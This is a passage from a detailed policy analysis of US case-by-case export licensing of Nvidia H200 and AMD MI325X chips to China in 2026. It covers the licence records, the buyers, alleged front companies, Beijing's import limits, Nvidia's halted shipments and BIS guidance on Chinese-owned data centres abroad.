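Some chips qualify for case-by-case review but are not subject to the tariff. The H100's memory is too slow for either of the tariff's ranges, and on Nvidia's published figures the H200 NVL's TPP is slightly too low. CNAS expects the government to approve only chips that are subject to the tariff. That would make government revenue a factor in approvals, although the rule does not list it as one.

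One objection to the earlier 15% arrangement with Nvidia was that it broke the ban on licence fees. ArentFox Schiff suggests that the tariff may let the government collect its share without doing so. IAPS doubts that the tariff would survive a court challenge but thinks that Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to bring one. The tariff also fits poorly with the government's stated reason for it, because Commerce was concerned that Americans depend on foreign chips, yet the tariff exempts most chips that Americans will use and applies to those that go abroad. The government can answer that the tariff rewards domestic production, since it would not apply to chips made in the United States.

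IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, equal to 0.13% of federal tax revenue in 2025. That estimate is consistent with 900,000 chips valued at $30,000 each. Trump can change the tariff. To help him decide whether to, the proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to report on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026.

### The case for selling the H200

BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in the press release that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". White House AI adviser David Sacks gave a more specific aim, which was to take market share from Huawei in China with what he called a "lagging" chip, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. The administration justified choosing the H200 partly on the grounds that it was 18 months behind Nvidia's latest products.

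According to Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), officials had considered everything from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market with them. Trump chose to allow H200 exports after concluding that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. One such system, the CloudMatrix 384, combines 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to compete with a Blackwell system. It is less efficient, but a buyer with enough electricity can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

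ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agrees in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) with Huang's earlier argument that American restrictions speed up China's chip industry. As evidence, ITIF points out that in September 2025 the Chinese government told companies to stop buying Nvidia products, soon after the United States allowed H20 sales. On this view, the American ban had been doing what the Chinese government wanted.

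The same evidence makes it less likely that American licences can win back the market. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). If Beijing limits purchases to protect Huawei, Nvidia gains few customers, although China also gains little computing power. Large sales would do the most for Nvidia's market share, but critics also consider them the most dangerous.

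### How much the chips would add

The two sides disagree most sharply about how many AI chips China can make. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that US officials expected Huawei could make a few million 910Cs in 2026. CNAS averaged two outside estimates and put China's production for the year at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s.

The exports would increase China's new supply by very different amounts under these estimates. CNAS's figures imply that a 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing power, so two million of them would equal about 1.5 million H200s. If Huawei made that many, exports at the cap of 890,000 would increase China's new supply by about 60%. On CNAS's own estimate of Chinese production, the increase would be nearly 230%. CNAS acknowledges that Chinese production could be much higher if China overcomes its shortage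 of high-bandwidth memory.

CNAS argues that the additional chips would be enough to train models that match or exceed the leading American models of early 2026. Chinese AI companies had called the chip shortage their main bottleneck. CNAS concedes that the American lead in computing power would still widen if US capacity kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed.

CSIS's *Export Controls* objects to using the controls to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade. If licensing decisions also depend on these aims, exporters cannot predict them from the security criteria alone.

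McGuire is more concerned that the government might apply the same formula to newer chips. He calculates that capping China's purchases of the GB300, a more advanced Blackwell product, at half of American sales could permit exports of 2.5 million chips. That would increase the computing power China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000% compared with relying on Chinese chips alone. IAPS noted that no law prevented such a change when the rule came out. BIS could open case-by-case review to Blackwell just by raising the two performance limits.

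## The decisions on the 2026 applications

Export licences are confidential, so for months the public learned of the first approvals under the January rule mainly from press reports. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS records of applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to Chinese companies. A BIS summary in the records, dated 11 May 2026, shows that companies had applied to export 3,444,160 of these chips. By then BIS had approved 879,868 of them in 21 licences, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

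Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee, used the committee's power under ECRA to disclose licence records. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that committee members voted for the release the same day. Mast's announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history. The 2021 data on Huawei and SMIC were mostly totals, but the new records cover individual applications, so readers can compare what Nvidia asked to sell to a buyer with what BIS allowed.

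Earlier accounts were incomplete. In May Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese firms to buy the H200. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in July that the department had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status, but he did not elaborate. A month later James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. The May records already listed 150,000 for Tencent, so a competitor relying on press reports would have underestimated what BIS was willing to approve.

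### The buyers

The committee's summary highlights four buyers: the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | Share of all approved chips | On the Pentagon's list at approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | At least 445,000 | 150,000 | 17.0% | Yes |
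| Alibaba | 950,000 | 75,000 | 8.5% | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | 4.9% | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% | No |
| All other buyers | At most 2.0 million | 607,868 | 69.1% | None that the committee singled out |
| Total | 3,444,160 | 879,868 | 100% | |

ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, is the source for the requests for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. According to that summary, BIS also approved Tencent's requests in full. This conflicts with an application that the committee highlighted, in which Nvidia asked on 19 December 2025 to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent and received approval for 75,000. Nvidia may have filed a later, smaller application for Tencent that BIS approved in full. A second licence for 75,000 chips would also explain the total of 150,000.

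Reuters' sources named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the other firms cleared by May. By November BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, including Tesla's Shanghai business, according to New York Times findings summarised in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The newspaper's sources put BYD's approval in the tens of thousands of chips, far more than the 4,000 in the May records. The sources may have been mistaken, or BIS may have approved more for BYD later.

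BIS continued to approve sales after 11 May. Ferreira (2026) reported in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* that in July BIS cleared the telecommunications company ZTE to buy H200s. ZTE is not among the buyers in the May summary, so the final number of approved chips is probably higher than 879,868.

### Nine licences for 75,000 chips

Nine of the 21 approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. Together they account for 675,000 chips, or 77% of the total, while the other 12 average about 17,000 each.

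BIS approved 75,000 chips nine times, even though Nvidia's application for Tencent asked for 445,000 and Alibaba's requests came to 950,000. Officials were probably applying a ceiling, because they would be unlikely to reach the same number each time if they had considered each buyer's needs and risks. The January rule doesn't contain this figure. Its only limit on volume is a cap at half of a chip's US shipments, so an exporter could not have predicted the result from the rule.

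Officials could defend a ceiling on security grounds. It limits how much computing power any one company gains, and it has the advantage IAPS saw in smaller batches, since a buyer still hoping for more chips has something to lose. But BIS could have published the number and saved exporters from negotiating orders several times too large. One argument against publishing it is that buyers might then split their orders among subsidiaries to collect several allowances. The approvals for Tencent and its subsidiaries total exactly twice 75,000, which suggests that the ceiling, if there was one, applied to each licence and not to the whole corporate group.

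Small requests did better than large ones in 2026. BIS approved all the chips requested for Baidu and BYD, but 8% of those Alibaba wanted. Between 2018 and 2023, large applications to supply listed Chinese companies also fared worse than small ones. BIS returned some of the 2026 applications without action.

### What one chip in four means

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, considered the approvals "not that many". Rasgon told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four and was evidently not approving everything "willy nilly". The share was 25.5% (879,868 of 3,444,160 chips). But Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought that BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny".

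The requests in the denominator of Rasgon's ratio may overstate demand, which would make the ratio less informative. The EAR require an exporter of AI chips to submit a purchase order or an equivalent contract with the application, but according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, the order can be contingent on the licence. A buyer risks little by signing an order that lapses if BIS refuses the licence, and it has a reason to order more than it needs if it expects officials to cut the quantity. As in the earlier licence data, some requests may also overlap, for instance if a cloud company ordered both Nvidia and AMD chips for the same data centre.

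A few very large requests also lower the approved share. Alibaba's 950,000 chips and the 445,000 in Nvidia's application for Tencent make up 41% of all chips requested. Without these requests and the 150,000 chips that BIS approved in response, the approved share is 36% (729,868 of 2,049,160).

The volume cap might explain the ratio better than scrutiny of the buyers does. In January CNAS estimated that the cap would allow exports equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, counting both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. BIS approved 879,868 chips. If the estimate was accurate, that was about as many as the rule permitted, and officials had to turn down most of the 3.44 million chips no matter who the buyers were.

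That comparison is rough. An MI325X has 1.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the approvals come to somewhat more than 879,868 H200 equivalents. The cap is also uncertain, since McGuire put it at one million H200s and it grows with American sales. Officials may therefore have approved far fewer chips than the cap allowed.

McGuire had expected the January rule's foundry condition to block most or all exports if officials read it faithfully. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips, so its officials must have read the condition loosely or accepted that many of the chips already existed.

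The significance of 880,000 chips also depends on how many China can make itself. The total is so close to CNAS's estimate of the cap that it would also add between about 60% and 230% to China's new supply, depending on Huawei's output. A single 75,000-chip licence covers 37 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, with the same TPP per chip. BIS approved less than companies asked for, but enough to change China's supply considerably if the chips were delivered. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

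### From application to approval

Nvidia filed its application for Tencent 11 days after Trump announced on social media that he would allow H200 sales, and 27 days before the January rule took effect. BIS's published policy was still a presumption of denial when Nvidia applied. Nvidia was relying on Trump's post, which proved a better guide to the outcome than the regulations then in force.

The Commerce Department defends the decisions by citing the later rule. After the release, the department said its approach follows a published rule that imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants before they qualify for case-by-case review. For an application filed in December, Nvidia would have had to add the required certifications afterwards. The 445,000 chips in that application would also have used about half of the estimated cap for a single customer.

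BIS must have issued most or all of the 21 licences in the 11 weeks or so before 11 May. *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* (Tom's Hardware) reports that David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House hearing nearly three months after Trump's announcement that the department had not yet approved any H200 sale to China. *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, gives a wider range for the approvals, from December 2025 to May 2026.

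Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, described a slower process, telling CNBC that review and licensing took over six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limits on quantity. The BIS summary came only 154 days after Trump's announcement, so Rizzo's description does not fit the licences in the summary unless the process began before the announcement. It could fit the programme as a whole, including later approvals such as ZTE's. The first licences were still slow compared with the 39 days in which BIS and the other agencies should finish an undisputed application if nothing pauses the count. The Tencent application was about two months old when Peters testified.

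There is better evidence that the volumes were limited than that the conditions were strict. The approved quantities are public, and BIS cut the largest requests. The January rule imposes many conditions, but several are hard to check once the chips are in China, and Rizzo did not explain how Nvidia or BIS enforced them.

### Companies on the Pentagon's list

BIS approved 272,000 chips for the four companies on the Pentagon's list, 30.9% of the total. McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that companies with this designation had received over 30% of the chips sent to China, and said that it "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review". The 30% figure refers to approved chips, few of which had arrived.

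The dates weaken part of this criticism. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew the new list, and named them again in June, according to ServerNews. These three were therefore not on the list when BIS approved their chips. Only Tencent was on it, and it accounts for 17% of the approved chips.

The February list weakens this excuse for the government. BIS had approved nothing until about the end of that month, so it almost certainly licensed the sales to Alibaba, Baidu and BYD after the Defense Department had named all three and then withdrawn the list. The department also reviews licence applications, and its reviewers could have known what it had published. They may have recommended approval anyway, perhaps because they judged the chips too old to matter much, or they may have recommended denial and were overruled.

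No published criterion prevented these approvals, because the January rule does not refer to the Pentagon's list. Commerce can argue that the rule and the list serve different purposes, because a company with ties to the armed forces may still want chips for a civilian service. Tencent, for example, could use H200s to run a chatbot or recommend videos. Critics can reply that Commerce can do little to stop a company from using the same chips for military work. Exporters could not have been sure from the rule alone, but they now know that a buyer's place on the Pentagon's list does not rule out a licence for 75,000 H200s.

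### New Matrix and Maginfra

Some applications also named companies that would handle the chips on the way to the buyer, for instance by building them into servers. Several of Nvidia's applications named three such companies, Maginfra of Beijing, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. The committee wrote that public reports had raised questions about the risk of diversion through these firms. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies" and suspected "smuggling fronts".

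Most of the evidence comes from New York Times reporters who visited the firms' addresses in China. Earlier in the year, BIS had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. The company's registered address was in a recently built industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) describe the premises as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling (*ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish translation of their article). The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's property managers had no record of it. The reporters also found little trace of New Matrix online.

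New Matrix was 17 months old when the article appeared on 7 November 2026. It was about six months old when Trump opened H200 sales, and less than a year old on the date of the BIS summary. Chinese corporate records connect two of its main owners to companies linked to Wise Road, a private equity firm, and its founder, Li Bin. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

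In September the same newspaper had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra's address. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The reporters also found that other approved companies, including Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of China's military. New Matrix did not respond to the New York Times or CNBC, and Maginfra did not respond to CNBC.

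This evidence does not prove that anyone diverted a chip. A new company might register an office before moving in, or do its assembly somewhere else, and the reporters visited months after the approval. But a legitimate server builder about to receive valuable chips could easily have shown a reporter its factory, and New Matrix did not answer. The link to Wise Road is indirect. The January rule excludes parties on the Entity List, and having shared owners does not put New Matrix on it. But the shared owners give officials a good reason to find out who controls the company before they approve it.

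Mast's accusation was more cautious than the phrase "fake companies" implies. He said it would be "of tremendous concern" if BIS had approved the sale of chips to these firms. An application can name an intermediary that isn't the buyer, so chips approved for a real cloud company might still pass through New Matrix. In that case, checking only the buyer would miss the firm best placed to divert the chips.

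A BIS spokesman told the New York Times that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. More officers may deter smuggling and help catch it, but neither the penalties nor the hiring explains how New Matrix passed its review. Rizzo replied for Nvidia that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". That reply addresses whether the army would want the chips, but not whether a listed company would.

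Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. An exporter could reasonably defend that rating for Tencent or Alibaba, which run large data centres and have obvious uses for the chips. It is harder to defend for an application that relied on a company less than a year old with almost no public record. Because the rating never varied, reviewers also couldn't use it to decide which applications needed a closer look. The exporters profit from approval, so officials had good reason to make their own assessment. Having US officials in China visit New Matrix's address would have taken BIS time, but that time would not have counted towards the 90-day limit.

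Screening against the Entity List also depends on how current the list is. In July Meeks criticised the Commerce Department for adding no Chinese companies to it since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. So BIS was reviewing the H200 applications without adding newly discovered front companies to the list that the January rule relies on.

### Pressure to approve

Three anonymous sources cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (November 2026) said Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that two of the three said Kessler told staff in some cases to approve exports over the objections of other departments. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, did not independently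 verify the sources' account.

Asking staff to work faster is not improper in itself, since Congress set a 30-day target in ECRA and Kessler was carrying out a policy that the president had announced. Approving a licence over an objection is more serious, but the procedure allows it, because the chair of the Operating Committee can overrule other departments unless they appeal. An appeal needs a political appointee's signature, and officials at Defense or State who had doubts about a sale that Trump had publicly promised might not have found an appointee willing to sign.

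The instruction would be harder to justify if Kessler gave it before the chair had considered the other departments' reasons, because the Operating Committee would then have been a formality. The public accounts do not establish whether this happened. They also date the pressure to "recent months", which in November could refer to approvals after 11 May, such as ZTE's, rather than to the 21 licences in the committee's records.

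BIS told its critics that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. The first point is compatible with The Information's report, since BIS can consult a department and then overrule it. The second point is fair, since BIS turned down or cut most of what exporters requested and had told Congress so before the committee made the figures public.

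The records give the outcomes but not the agencies' reasons. BIS may have cut Alibaba's chips from 950,000 to 75,000 because of the volume cap, the needs of American customers, a ceiling for each licence or doubts about Alibaba itself. An exporter would prepare its next application differently depending on the reason. If the reason was the volume cap, Nvidia could expect to be allowed more exports as its American sales grew. If it was doubts about Alibaba, Nvidia would need better evidence on that company's security and customers. The records also do not make clear whether Defense objected to the sales to Tencent, or whether anyone at BIS looked into New Matrix's owners. Senators will have a chance to ask on 17 December 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify under oath, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks*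 (2026).

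## What happened to the approved chips

By May 2026, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies, but no buyer had received an H200. A US licence permits a sale but doesn't oblige Nvidia to ship, the customer to buy or China to let the chips in. Nvidia made some deliveries over the following months, then announced in November that it had stopped.

### The terms of the first licences

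Nvidia disclosed the first H200 licence in its February 2026 annual report. The licence allowed "small amounts" to go to specific customers in China and required an inspection in the United States before any shipment. BIS probably issued it within days of the House hearing at which Peters said the Commerce Department had approved no such sale.

"Small" is relative to Nvidia's size. At $30,000 a chip, the price that fits IAPS's estimate of tariff revenue, one of the later licences for 75,000 chips would be worth $2.25 billion, about 2.5% of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in the quarter to 26 July.

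Nvidia could agree on terms with BIS and still face demands from one of the other reviewing departments. Long bargaining over conditions might explain the slow process the company described, but so would a slow queue.

The inspection also made the chips subject to the 25% import tariff. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its July-quarter report that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000, Nvidia earns its company-wide gross margin of 75% before the tariff, and it declares the chip to customs at the full price. The chip costs $7,500 to make and the duty is another $7,500, so Nvidia's gross profit falls from $22,500 to $15,000, which still leaves the sale very profitable.

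Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and supply commitments it no longer expected to need. That was less than a tenth of the H20 charge in 2025, probably in large part because Nvidia could sell spare H200s elsewhere.

### Beijing's own case-by-case control

After Washington allowed H20 sales in 2025, Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia products. Beijing was also slow to let in the H200. Nvidia said in its February report that it did not know whether China would allow any imports. On 21 May, MLex (2026) reported that Beijing had not yet formally approved them. Three months later, Nvidia was still telling investors that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for and that the Chinese government had restricted sales.

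The Chinese government wanted to reduce dependence on American technology, but its internet companies needed more computing power than domestic suppliers could provide. In July The Information reported a compromise, which Reuters summarises in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). Officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, with total approvals that might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running trained models.

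The first import approvals followed in August. James reported that China had let in H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case licences, but that most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Beijing's policy therefore resembled the American one, with officials deciding company by company and limiting the quantity. It also treated chips differently depending on their use, which worked against both main American arguments. Nvidia's supporters wanted Chinese developers to keep building on its software, but Beijing was reserving much of the work of running models for Huawei and other domestic suppliers. American officials had designed the earlier chip limits mainly to slow the training of Chinese models, but Beijing would admit the H200 for training.

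The two governments' rules also left Chinese buyers with few places to put the chips. The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad, so Tencent could not count on sending its H200s to a data centre in Singapore. Beijing would not let most of the chips into the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious remaining location, because US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020 and Beijing controls what crosses from there into the mainland.

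### Why reports of each buyer's allowance differ

Press reports give very different numbers for what a single Chinese company could have, mostly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 75,000 for Alibaba; 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries | Chips that BIS had approved by 11 May |
| Up to 100,000 per company | The US allowance, as James understood it in August |
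| Fewer than 200,000 for all companies | Imports that Beijing might approve, as reported in July |
| About 10,000 each for several large internet companies | Chips that buyers had obtained by early November |

Only the first two figures conflict. Tencent's 150,000 is higher than James's figure, which may cover a single licence or legal entity. BIS may also have changed some allowances between May and August. The BIS records are better evidence of what officials had approved by May, because James's number was an outside estimate.

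The gap between the first and last figures matters more to anyone planning a sale. A company with a US licence for 75,000 chips that obtained 10,000 would have received 13% of its allowance. Nvidia could not have predicted that percentage from the EAR, however well it understood BIS, because the percentage depended on a second government's decisions.

### The shipment record

Reuters reported in May that nobody had delivered any chips, but shipments had begun by 14 July. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also called the number "trivial". Quaggin reported that this number covered deliveries of "H200s and equivalents" to both Hong Kong and the mainland. The equivalents would include AMD's MI325X.

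Nvidia's accounts give a clearer picture from then on:

| Period | Nvidia's licensed sales to China |
|---|---|
| To late February 2026 | No H200 revenue |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Less than 1% of data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion, so under $890 million |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| After the November announcement | No further shipments planned |

The $2.4 billion covers all licensed data-centre chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H20 and H200. Licensed H20 sales had come to only about $60 million in the half-year to February, so most of the total was probably for H200s.

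Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the October quarter, of which licensed sales to China made up about 2%. In August it had forecast total revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Total revenue was $115.8 billion, and the Chinese sales accounted for almost a third of the difference.

If Nvidia declared the chips at their full sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million. IAPS had estimated that the tariff could raise up to $6.75 billion.

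### The chips in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Three people said that small quantities had also travelled by indirect routes and through intermediaries.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, that many chips would cost $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the two quarters to 25 October were at most about $3.3 billion. That is less than $5,500 a chip, even if every chip sold went into the Hong Kong stockpile. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, because nearly all of the chips would have had to reach Hong Kong in the 16 weeks after he called the number so far trivial.

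Nvidia might still own some of the chips and so not have recorded their sale. But it would then have sent billions of dollars' worth of products to Hong Kong without knowing whether customers could take them, and it describes its H200 shipments as "limited". The stockpile could also include chips that traders obtained from Nvidia's customers in other countries, or Reuters' sources could have overstated its size. There may well be a large stock in Hong Kong, but the revenue figures are better evidence of how many chips Nvidia sold under its licences.

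Prices on the mainland suggest that few chips were getting through. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Rising demand for AI would also push the price up, but a price this high is hard to explain if the large internet companies already had hundreds of thousands of H200s.

### Why Nvidia stopped

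Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call on 17 November that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Nvidia left them out of its next forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely cause. Nvidia had told investors in August that the restrictions were preventing sales, and it would gain little by adding to its stock of chips that customers could not import. The tariff made the trade less attractive, but it is unlikely to have stopped the trade on its own, because Nvidia would still keep half of the price as gross profit in the example above.

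The timing also points to politics in Washington. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months to sell the H200, had resigned the week before, and his departure drew new scrutiny to Chinese companies' access to Nvidia's chips. The government issued new rules on remote access the day before the call. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that on the day of the call Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A board with these concerns might decide that 2% of data-centre revenue was too little to justify the trouble.

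Limited supply may also have contributed. Nvidia began its H200 shipments after writing down excess stock, and once it had sold that stock it would have needed TSMC to make more. New production for China would have competed with Nvidia's more advanced chips for capacity and made the January rule's foundry condition harder to meet. But Nvidia has not given this explanation.

There is less reason to think that BIS ordered the halt. An Nvidia spokesperson said on 20 November that shipments had stopped despite prior approvals, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. The Treasury does not review these applications, so Bessent's opinion does not bind BIS. But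 he probably would not have said this if the administration had just decided to end H200 sales. Exporters could take his remark as a sign that the case-by-case policy would continue, but not as an assurance about their own licences.

### From approvals to computing power

The sales figures give a rough estimate of how many of the approved chips China has. In the debate over the licences, critics such as McGuire have sometimes treated all approved chips as ones that China has.

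At an average of $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's licensed sales of at most $3.3 billion would be about 110,000 H200s, or one-eighth of the number BIS had approved by May. At an average of $20,000, they would be about 165,000. These estimates leave out AMD's chips, for which there is no sales figure, although Kessler's testimony implies that very few had arrived by mid-July.

| Assumption | H200s | Increase in China's new supply for 2026 |
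|---|---|---|
| Every approved chip arrives | About 880,000 | About 60% to 230% |
| Every chip Nvidia sold arrives, at $30,000 each | About 110,000 | About 7% to 28% |
| Five companies receive 10,000 each | 50,000 | About 3% to 13% |

The lower percentage in each row assumes that Huawei makes two million 910C chips in 2026, and the higher one uses CNAS's much smaller estimate of Chinese production. The last row assumes that "several" companies means five. Under any of these assumptions, approvals greatly overstate what China gained from licensed sales by November.

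Even the smaller quantities could matter to a single company. An allotment of 10,000 H200s is nearly five times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Beijing was also directing these chips to training, so a company could concentrate them on its most ambitious models.

The total could still change after the halt in November. If the Chinese government reversed its position, any chips already in Hong Kong could cross into the mainland without a new shipment from Nvidia. Companies could also install them in Hong Kong data centres, and engineers in Shenzhen or Beijing could use them remotely.

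Licensing records also leave out the products that Chinese companies buy instead. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export limits. The orders had a combined list price of more than $35 billion, over 14 times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter. These figures are for orders, not deliveries, so they should be treated with the same caution as the H200 approvals.

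## Chinese companies' data centres outside China

A Chinese company that can't get enough AI chips at home can use chips in another country instead. Whether this requires a US licence depends on who owns the chips, where they are and how much computing power the company uses. BIS addressed this in guidance on 31 May 2026 and in a new rule that November.

### Buying and renting abroad

Suppose a company in Beijing wants the computing power of 1,000 Nvidia B200s. BIS reviews applications to export these chips to China with a presumption of denial. A rule based only on destination would stop Nvidia from shipping the chips to Beijing but not to Kuala Lumpur. The company could set up a Malaysian subsidiary to buy them there, and its engineers in Beijing could train a model on them remotely.

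The 2023 headquarters test covers chip purchases by a company whose parent is in China, but not purchases by a Malaysian cloud company that has no Chinese parent and rents the chips to a company in Beijing.

Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips that they could not buy, because BIS did not consider renting an export. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, the bureau concluded that the EAR do not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a customer who sends data to a chip in Malaysia and gets the results back receives none of these.

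### The guidance of 31 May 2026

By 2026 some exporters doubted whether the headquarters test was still in force. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the test for the most powerful chips from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, where it became part of a worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it did not restore the old text, so the test remained inside a requirement that BIS was not enforcing. For the weaker class of AI chips, the test had stayed in section 744.23, as Baker McKenzie points out, so exporters had less reason to doubt it.

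On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that Chinese companies now faced no effective restriction on access to the most advanced chips, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS responded on 31 May with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company operated. BIS's decision not to enforce the worldwide requirement applied only to other buyers.

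BIS presented this as a restatement of existing law, and Baker McKenzie agrees that dropping the Diffusion Rule effectively restored the 2023 test. The January 2026 rule also supports BIS's reading. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China, which would have had little purpose if sales to those operations needed no licence. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the presumption could still have applied in countries where every buyer needed a licence.

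Others thought BIS had closed a gap. Tech Times cites a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had accidentally allowed the sales. Some Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan that obtained advanced chips, sometimes on the theory that US controls did not apply. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule only about a year earlier.

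BIS has the better legal argument, since it had promised only not to enforce "new" requirements, and the headquarters test was older. But its announcement had made the law unclear, and BIS did not clarify it for a year. If BIS only restated the law, anyone who sold chips to these subsidiaries during that year broke it, though they could argue in a penalty case that the government had not given them fair warning.

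The guidance let "bona fide operators" of the data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, but it did not define the term. Hogan Lovells reads this relief as covering chips that arrived without a required licence. BIS did not extend the same relief to sellers. It presumably offered the concession because it thought some companies had relied on the other reading.

### A binding rule, not a proposal

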